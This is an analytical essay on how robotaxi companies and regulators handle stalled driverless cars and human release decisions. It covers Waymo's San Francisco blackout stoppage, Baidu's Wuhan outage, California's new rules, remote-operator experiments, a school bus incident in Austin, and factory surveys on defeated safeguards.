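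Half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines. The Senate report criticises this partly because of the transmission delay, which is 250 milliseconds to the overseas staff and 150 to those in the United States. The difference could matter if a car needed advice urgently, but it is negligible for a car that has already waited several minutes. Overseas staff have an advantage in a local disaster, since an earthquake in California would not stop them from coming to work, though they would still need a working connection to the cars.

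Several companies told the senator's office that their cars often pull off the road if they cannot communicate with a remote assistant in time. In San Francisco, however, some Waymo cars stayed at the intersections. Perhaps they were designed to pull off the road when the connection broke but not when it worked and no assistant was free, a difference that people on the street could not see.

### Fewer questions or more capacity

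Waymo's main remedy was to let its cars make more decisions without human help. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that the company can now mark a region as having a blackout, and cars there no longer need to contact remote assistance at a dark signal. In the queue example, this gives a single answer for every car in the area. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

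The remedy suits a district-wide power cut, because a remote assistant can add little to the observation that a signal is dark. However, police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions that day, and a car that treats such a junction as a four-way stop may drive when an officer wants it to wait. The cars therefore need to recognise when an officer is directing traffic, or keep asking an assistant about those junctions. Waymo has not published how often an assistant told a car not to proceed, so outsiders cannot estimate how much protection the old checks gave.

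Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in an analysis carried by LexisNexis that after a failure in a blackout, regulators should demand proof that robotaxis would handle an earthquake properly. Missy Cummings of George Mason University saw a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The city's filing asks companies to match their emergency plans to the size of their fleets and to test the plans with public agencies in tabletop exercises and, on request, on the road. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who called the hearing, wanted Waymo to be able to expand its staff quickly in an emergency.

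Waymo replied to the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issue the commission needed to address in its current rulemaking, citing its improvements and a team of incident managers who work around the clock. The team existed in some form before communication with the city broke down, so it is weak evidence that the next emergency will go better. An exercise in which dispatchers call the hotline while hundreds of simulated cars request help would be stronger evidence.

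More staff alone cannot solve the problem. To keep every wait below two minutes if all 3,000 cars sent a request at once, Waymo would need 1,500 assistants on duty, more than 20 times as many as now. Software updates have limits too. After an earthquake, for example, a blackout marker would not help a car judge whether a cracked bridge is safe. Cars also need an acceptable way to wait when no answer comes. A car that moved to the side of the road after a minute without a reply would keep the lane open, if there were free space it could reach without help.

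Smith has argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition should include a minimum standard. In his view, a car that pauses in an active lane in a way a human driver would not is arguably Level 3 rather than driverless. A company that advertises driverless cars would then have a strong incentive to improve how its cars wait.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The next large stoppage happened in Wuhan, in central China, where robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service began to stall at 20:57, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reported that a police officer put the number affected at 100 or more. Police suspected a system failure and reported no injuries, but online videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of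 the stationary cars from behind.

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes how a car carrying a passenger named Lu Guanggu stopped abruptly on an elevated ring road. Customer service did not answer his calls, and after about 30 minutes he heard a recorded message that the cause was a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system had responded. Lu could have opened the door but stayed inside because of the traffic. The 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. The Republic reports that the screen in another car displayed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came.

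Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's central system, because the driving software was unlikely to fail in so many cars at once. Lu's experience fits this explanation, since his car could still drive when it received a response. But neither Baidu nor the government had published the cause by late July.

If Zhu is right, the Wuhan stoppage calls for a different remedy from the San Francisco one. Waymo's staff in San Francisco were reachable, but there were too few of them. More operators would not have helped in Wuhan because they would have had no connection to the cars. Cars that depend on a central system need to be able to reach a safe place by themselves when that system becomes unavailable, as Zhu also recommended.

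### Suspending a service and letting it return

A company can suspend its service within minutes, but its cars are then still on the road. In San Francisco, Waymo let passengers finish their trips and told other cars to pull over, then brought them back to the depots in waves. This avoided leaving passengers on dark streets, but the city received most of its complaints in the two hours after the suspension. If a company suspends service only after a queue of cars waiting for release has formed, it has to clear the streets when some of its cars are already stuck. Waymo told the hearing that the electricity company's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic, which may have made delaying the suspension seem reasonable at the time.

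Waymo also decided by itself when to resume. Power was back in most of the area the next day, which removed the cause of the surge. But Waymo was still introducing its software changes three days after the outage, so another large blackout in that period could have produced the same queue.

In April, the Chinese government stopped issuing new autonomous vehicle permits, so companies could not add robotaxis, start new trials or expand to other cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*. Baidu also had to suspend its service in Wuhan. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports that the authorities finished an industry-wide review in late June and then gradually resumed issuing permits in some cities. Residents have seen Baidu's cars in Wuhan again since early July,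 some with safety drivers. Much of this comes from unnamed sources and social media.

A safety driver makes a cautious return possible, because the driver can move the car if the fault recurs. But the cause is still secret, so other companies cannot check whether their cars have the same weakness, and the public cannot judge whether Baidu has fixed it.

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permits the cars to drive, and the CPUC permits them to carry passengers. Either can suspend its permit, as the DMV did with Cruise in 2023. In January 2026 the CPUC asked companies how a suspended service should return. One proposal would let CPUC staff restore permits for pilot services, and for services with a driver on board, once the DMV had restored its own permit and the company had shown how it resolved the problem. For driverless services, the company would have to submit a formal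 letter with the same evidence. Waymo wanted staff to be able to restore those permits too, with a letter required only in exceptional cases.

Waymo's version would be faster, but it would make the CPUC rely more on the DMV's judgement. That is reasonable when a defect in the driving software caused the suspension, but less so when the cause was that passengers could not reach anybody for an hour, because this concerns the passenger service itself.

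### California's new powers

The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, and the parts on emergency response took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. Several address what went wrong in San Francisco, although a law of 2024 had already called for some of them:

- Companies must answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds, as California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports.
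- Emergency officials can declare an area off limits. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it.
- Emergency staff must have access to a manual override, and companies must update their plans for working with them every year, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.
- Companies must report when their vehicles become immobilised, and remote assistants must meet standards for licences and training.
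- The DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in certain weather, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains.

The 30-second rule is easy to check and would have exposed the hotline's problems in June 2025. The two-minute rule is weaker than it sounds because it sets a deadline for the company's instruction, and a car stuck behind other vehicles or waiting for an answer may be unable to obey. At 17:32, the city sent its first message to avoid the area around the fire near Grant Avenue, and 21 minutes later a dispatcher was still waiting to speak to Waymo about the car in the way. Companies that break the rule risk permit restrictions or a suspension.

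Before these rules, the DMV could suspend a permit, but a limit on fleet size is a more proportionate response to a failure that occurs only in blackouts. In the queue example, halving the number of cars on the road would cut requests from 30 to 15 a minute, which 20 operators could answer without a backlog. The DMV could then raise the limit as the company showed in exercises that it could handle more cars. The DMV would need to know how often the cars request help and how long each answer takes to set the limit sensibly. All seven companies declined to give the Senate inquiry this information in full.

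## How well people judge whether to release

Shorter queues get a stopped car an answer sooner, but the answer can still be wrong. The argument that a person should release a stopped machine rests on these premises:

- The person knows something relevant that the machine does not.
- The person has time to use this knowledge.
- The person is free to refuse.
- The person refuses when refusal is right.
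- The person does not depend on the same faulty data as the machine.

A human release reliably prevents a dangerous restart only if all five conditions hold. If each held independently in nine out of ten dangerous cases, the person would prevent 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, of dangerous restarts. In practice the conditions often fail together, because an operator with a long queue has less time to look and feels more pressure to approve. Failing together raises the overall percentage above 59 but concentrates the failures in the busiest hours.

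### What a remote operator can know

Unlike a railway signaller, a remote operator often gets information only from the stopped vehicle. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Motional says that its remote agents have access only to the car's exterior sensors and cameras. They can't see or hear the passengers, so they would not notice one about to open a door.

Such an agent can still interpret the pictures better than the software, for example by reading a handwritten "road closed" sign. But this advantage disappears if the relevant object is not in the pictures. Somebody in the car could feel a bump, hear a shout, or get out and look under the wheels.

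Britain's code of practice for trials lets a remote operator replace the safety driver in the car only if the operator can have the same level of oversight. *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues, 2021) found it unclear how a company could demonstrate that level of oversight.

### An experiment with a visual alert

*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) reports a test of how screen design affects people who monitor several automated cars. The 24 participants played remote operators who could neither drive nor advise the cars. When they thought a car was stuck, they assigned it to an imaginary colleague.

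Each participant completed four 15-minute trials, with three, five, seven and nine cars. Every car appeared as a video with a timer, a short message giving the reason for any stop, and a coloured border. Green meant the car was not stopped. The border turned amber after 10 seconds at standstill, which meant the stop was probably temporary, and red meant it might be permanent. About once every ten minutes, each car got into a situation designed to tempt the participant to intervene. With nine cars, such a situation arose about every 67 seconds.

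In each trial, the researchers left out the amber alert for one car's last event. Half of these events were designed to prompt an intervention, and half were harmless waits of similar length. Participants intervened more often without the alert, both in the events designed to prompt an intervention (p = 0.004) and in the harmless ones (p = 0.002). The researchers had expected participants to overlook more stuck cars without it. The alert therefore reduced needless interventions, but also some that might have been necessary.

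The longer a car stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene, with a correlation of 0.83. Bogg and Birrell attribute the interventions to a preference for acting over waiting, and to the tension an unfinished event creates. They suggest that the alert reassured people because the car seemed aware of its situation.

Another possible explanation is that participants reasonably suspected a fault. In the events without an alert, the border did not change colour, so it presumably stayed green, which meant "not stopped", even though the car was stationary. The missing alert also always came at the end of a car's sequence, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

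The car's message had the strongest effect. Participants helped 92 per cent of the time when the message requested help, and left the car alone 94 per cent of the time when it did not. This is efficient if the message is correct, but operators who nearly always adopt the car's assessment add little protection when it is wrong. The paper does not report how often participants recognised a wrong message, which would be the most useful figure for designing a release.

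The participants could only call for help, not release a car. An operator with a release button might plausibly feel the same urge to end a standstill and release the car too early, but the experiment did not test this.

### Seconds to decide

According to Waymo's letter to the senator, a remote agent answers a car's request, usually within seconds, and then returns to a pool to wait for a request from another car. Agents do not continuously watch any car, so they have to understand each new scene without having seen what led up to it.

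Suppose an agent needs 3 seconds to read the question and 2 seconds to check each of four camera views. Answering takes 11 seconds if the agent checks every view and 5 if they check only the front. The front view is enough for most requests, but an agent who checks only that view would miss a child approaching from the side. When requests pile up, as they did in San Francisco, agents have a reason to skip the other views.

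A car that has stopped somewhere safe can usually wait the extra 6 seconds. The decision is harder on a motorway, where waiting is itself dangerous. A company could therefore set different target times for different places, instead of measuring all agents by the same average.

Long shifts also affect attention. Tesla's letter describes shifts with 7.5 hours of active work, two 15-minute breaks and a 30-minute lunch break. Tesla's software checks for inattentive operators, and operators who report fatigue do not have to continue. The letter gives no results on whether decisions get worse towards the end of a shift.

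### Drivers whose car has stopped itself

A person in the driver's seat can look around directly, but may have been doing something else until moments before. In *What Just Happened?*, Cortez, Large and Burnett (2021) studied this situation in a driving simulator at the University of Nottingham. Sixteen experienced drivers, aged 21 to 65, each made three 8-minute drives in an automated car on a dual carriageway. The first two drives included routine requests to take over.

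During the third drive, the participants played an absorbing game on a tablet. An experimenter, acting as the car's monitoring system, judged them inattentive. A voice announced, "You are inattentive, a safe stop will begin in 5 seconds." The car then changed lanes and stopped on the hard shoulder, with its controls disabled during the manoeuvre. The researchers had not told the participants that the car could do this.

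In interviews afterwards, participants described surprise, panic, frustration and anger. Some had expected to regain control by pressing a pedal, as they would with cruise control, and one gripped the steering wheel because they thought the car was checking for hands on it. Several insisted they had been ready to drive. Participants generally rated their own ability above the system's and other drivers', and some supported the system taking control from other drivers who behaved unsafely.

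Most eventually accepted that stopping had probably been the safest option. One also considered that drivers may wrongly believe they are alert enough.

The drivers' confidence matters because UN Regulation No. 157 lets a driver pull away manually after such a stop without a new attention check. If people feel ready to drive immediately after playing a game, that feeling is weak evidence that they are ready. However, the small interview study did not let participants drive on, so it did not test whether they would have driven safely. Some may have been right that they were attentive enough.

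Drivers may also become less critical with experience. The RAC Foundation's *Drivers and conditionally-autonomous cars* (2019) reports that drivers in an earlier week-long simulator study at Nottingham quickly developed high trust in the automation.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended, so Texas law required drivers to stop and wait. A vehicle with an automated driving system passed the bus. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating, and its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account.

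An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus on the Waymo car's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. The vehicle behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

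Here the software had correctly stopped the vehicle, but a person wrongly released it. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account does not describe what the agent saw or how long they looked.

The senator's office asked whether the agent had held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had supplied outdated information. The agent was in Michigan, so the longer delay to Waymo's overseas staff cannot explain the agent's answer. An ordinary delay of a fraction of a second probably does not explain it either, because the stop arms stayed out until after the car had moved off. A frozen picture or a poor view of the bus could have misled the agent, but the published facts do not show that either happened. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company tests its agents for colour blindness, so the agent could probably recognise red lights.

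The question may have contributed because it covers both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. "No" could mean that the vehicle is not a school bus, that its signals are off, or that the agent cannot see any active signals. The question is also only about a fact, with no mention that one of the answers will set the car moving. The other vehicles may also have misled the agent, because traffic flowing past a bus makes it look as if nobody has to stop.

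All seven companies in the Senate inquiry claimed that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considers this case a reason to doubt the claim. Software can reject an answer only if it has better evidence of its own. The Waymo car sent the question because its software was uncertain whether the signals were active, so it had little basis for rejecting the wrong answer it received. Software can better protect against other mistakes, such as an instruction to drive into a wall that its lidar detects clearly.

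### Defeated safeguards and the freedom to refuse

A person who is formally responsible for a release may not be free to withhold it. There is little direct evidence on how often operators approve a restart against their own judgement, but surveys of defeated safeguards provide indirect evidence by showing what happens in factories when a safety measure gets in the way of work. Someone defeats a safeguard by bypassing or disabling it, for example by fixing a spare actuator to a gate switch so that the controller always registers the gate as closed. Opening the gate then no longer stops the robot, so nobody has to decide whether to release it.

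*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), published by the German accident insurers, was the first large study of the subject. It was based on general assessments from about 1,000 safety experts and detailed examinations of about 200 machines. According to KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), the study found that workers had temporarily or permanently defeated about 37 per cent of protective devices, on new machines as well as old ones. A common reason was that the machine had no safe way of being set up, adjusted or repaired. For example, a technician who has to watch a tool move to find a fault cannot do so if opening the gate always stops the tool.

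DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a newer survey, from 2020 to 2022, of 839 people, most of them safety professionals. On average, they estimated that safeguards were defeated temporarily on 17.2 per cent of machines and permanently on 10 per cent, or 27.2 per cent in total.

This is lower than the 2006 figure, but the two are not directly comparable because the older one counts protective devices on metalworking machines and the newer one counts machines in many industries. In wood and metal companies, the estimate was still 39.6 per cent of machines. More than half of the respondents believed that the practice had declined over ten years, but the two surveys do not prove this.

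Respondents most often associated the practice with troubleshooting (63 per cent), followed by set-up (52 per cent) and repair (51 per cent). They reported it far more often for movable guards such as gates than for devices such as light curtains, which interfere less with work.

About half of the respondents said that a superior had known about a defeated safeguard, and only 17 per cent could rule this out. More than a fifth had seen a manufacturer's employees defeat a safeguard, usually during installation or testing. The survey also compared companies by whether managers tolerated the practice.

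| | Managers tolerate it | Managers do not tolerate it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with defeated safeguards | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with permanently defeated safeguards | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Companies with an accident caused by defeating | 36.8% | 17.9% |

The comparison suggests, but does not prove, that management has a strong influence. A respondent who inspects machines closely is more likely to discover defeated safeguards, past accidents and managers who knew about them, which would produce the same pattern. The insurers also recruited respondents at trade fairs, in journals and on social media, so people with a special interest in the subject may be overrepresented. The percentages are respondents' estimates, not counts from inspections.

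The surveys measure how often people remove a stop, not how often they would refuse a restart if they were free to. But if a manager accepts a bypassed gate because it keeps production going, an operator has little reason to expect praise for keeping a robot stopped. At the Ajin plant, supervisors themselves walked into the robot cell without locks, so a worker who insisted on lockout would have had to slow down their own boss.

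### How approval becomes a habit

People who see frequent false stops learn that approval is nearly always right. If moving would be dangerous in only 10 of 10,000 requests for release, an operator who approves every request without looking is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

An operator who clicks without looking is faster than a careful one. If a proper look takes 15 seconds and a click without looking takes 3, a careful operator with 300 requests per shift spends an extra hour on them. A company that ranks its staff by response time will rate the careless operator higher.

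Now suppose a careful operator refuses 8 of the 10 dangerous requests and, by mistake, 2 per cent of the 9,990 safe ones. About 200 of the roughly 208 refusals, or 96 per cent, delayed a car for no reason. The manager has little way to notice the 8 correct ones, because no accident followed. Even a well-meaning manager could conclude that the operator is too cautious.

The operator also gets little practice in recognising danger. At 300 requests per shift, a dangerous one arrives about once every three or four shifts, and the operator may never find out. British train drivers who reset the brake and continued had a similar problem if most of their earlier brake applications had turned out harmless.

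Random audits may not show whether operators would refuse a dangerous request. Tesla's letter describes random checks of help requests, after which the company temporarily withdraws operators who need more coaching. If one request in 1,000 should be refused, a random sample of 50 has only about a 5 per cent chance of including one, so the audit mostly shows how operators handle ordinary requests. Companies could add recorded scenes that contain a known danger to the training or the queue and count how many the operators catch.

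### Designing the release decision

Showing people the cause of a stop helps them respond to the actual problem. In Bogg and Birrell's experiment, 54 per cent of the needless interventions occurred while passengers were getting in or out, because the screen did not show whether they had finished. Participants suggested interior cameras or updated messages. An update such as "door open, passenger leaving" would explain the wait and give an operator a fact to compare with the picture.

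The paper recommends displaying a confirmation when the car is performing as expected and no message when it is uncertain. This is risky for a release, because a missing message could also mean the connection or the display has failed. A clear "cause unknown" message would be safer. The stated cause can be wrong, as it was for the Cruise taxi, so the operator should also see the evidence for it.

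A required check should have an answer that the operator can get only by looking. It is easy to answer yes to "Is it safe to continue?" without looking. For a school bus, the screen could instead display the questions "Are the red lights flashing?" and "Is a stop arm out?", each with the answers "yes", "no" and "cannot tell". The car would move only after the operator answered "no" to both. The second reset button inside a robot cell works on a similar principle. An agent could still guess, and nobody appears to have published a test of such questions with remote agents.

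The software can also check some conditions before it accepts a command. According to Tesla's letter, its cars accept direct remote control only if they start from standstill, the connection is good enough and the vehicle's systems are working properly. The operator then doesn't have to judge conditions that the car can check more reliably, but this provides no protection if the system check is wrong.

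A second person helps most if the two judge separately. Suppose the software considers it 70 per cent likely that a bus has active signals, and an agent gives the wrong answer in 2 per cent of cases. If the agent answers "no", the probability that the signals are active is still

0.7 × 0.02 ÷ (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98) ≈ 4.5 per cent

If a second agent, whose errors are independent, also answers "no", the chance that this answer is wrong falls to about 0.1 per cent. The errors are not independent if both agents look at the same blurred picture, or if the second can see the first one's answer. A second opinion also doubles the work, so companies would have to reserve it for situations where a mistake could kill somebody and waiting is fairly safe, such as a stopped school bus.

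Evidence on whether a second person in the car helps is mixed. The University of Nottingham's *Having a passenger present could improve safety for drivers in semi-autonomous cars* (2024) describes a simulator study of 17 drivers, each with a front-seat passenger. The passengers helped drivers decide when manual control was necessary and kept them awake, but also distracted them, and drivers still had difficulty taking back control. Each pair could talk freely, so the study does not show how well two separate approvals would work.

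An independent sensor helps with faulty data, a problem that a second person cannot solve. For example, a school bus could transmit whether its stop arms are extended, so that the car would not need to recognise the lights. The car would still have to wait if the transmission failed. In the German survey, 72 per cent of respondents named intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that distinguish people from machinery, as an effective way to keep people from defeating protective devices. This was the most frequently chosen measure, followed by a clear commitment by management at 67 per cent. These figures reflect expert opinion rather than measured effectiveness.

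Fewer needless stops make every other check easier. If better software removed 90 per cent of the safe requests in the earlier example, the operator would receive 999 safe requests and the same 10 dangerous ones. With the same error rates, the operator would refuse about 28 requests, 8 of them correctly. The share of refusals that were correct would rise from 4 to 29 per cent, and the operator would have ten times as long for each request. However, the software might also remove some of the 10 requests that should be refused. In factories, machines that jam less often, or that have a safe mode for finding faults, similarly give workers one less reason to bypass the gate.

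Companies can sometimes avoid the decision altogether. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating when buses commonly pick up and drop off pupils, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the US vehicle safety regulator to the company. This would prevent errors by both software and agents at those times, but the service would be unavailable during busy hours.

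### A weak human check and a faulty self-check

Defenders of human release can reply that even an unreliable person may be better than a car that wrongly releases itself. Waymo's school bus incidents in late 2025 support this reply. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes cars that slowed or stopped for a bus and then moved off while the bus's signals were still active.

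The cause was a function meant to keep Waymo's cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars then wrongly calculated that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and by 17 November it had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles. There were no crashes. If each of these cars had needed approval from a person who noticed the signals only half the time, about half of the violations would not have happened.

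But this holds only if the car needs the person's approval as well as the software's. Suppose that, in dangerous situations, the software wrongly permits movement in 10 per cent of cases and the person in 50 per cent, and that their errors are independent. If the car moves only when both permit it, it moves in 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 per cent of dangerous cases, half the software's own error rate. If permission from either is enough, it moves in 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 55 per cent, more than five times the software's rate.

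On 12 January, the software was uncertain and the car proceeded on the agent's answer. If nobody had answered, the car would presumably have kept waiting. The "or/and" in the European rules on driverless vehicles allows designs in which a person can only veto a restart and designs in which a person can also restart the vehicle when the software is uncertain. A manufacturer that cites human confirmation as a safety measure should therefore specify which design it uses.

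A veto also has drawbacks. If a person had to approve every departure from a stopped school bus, agents would receive many requests that the software could have handled correctly, which would encourage them to approve requests habitually without looking. Designers might also accept weaker software, expecting a person to catch its mistakes.

It is not yet possible to tell whether Waymo's software or its agents make more of these errors. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA has opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the violations happened after the software update. The NTSB is also examining an incident from 14 January and, according to Talk1370 (2026), has added one from 25 March. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. Neither Waymo nor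 the regulators have published how many of the later violations followed an agent's answer and how many followed a decision by the software alone.
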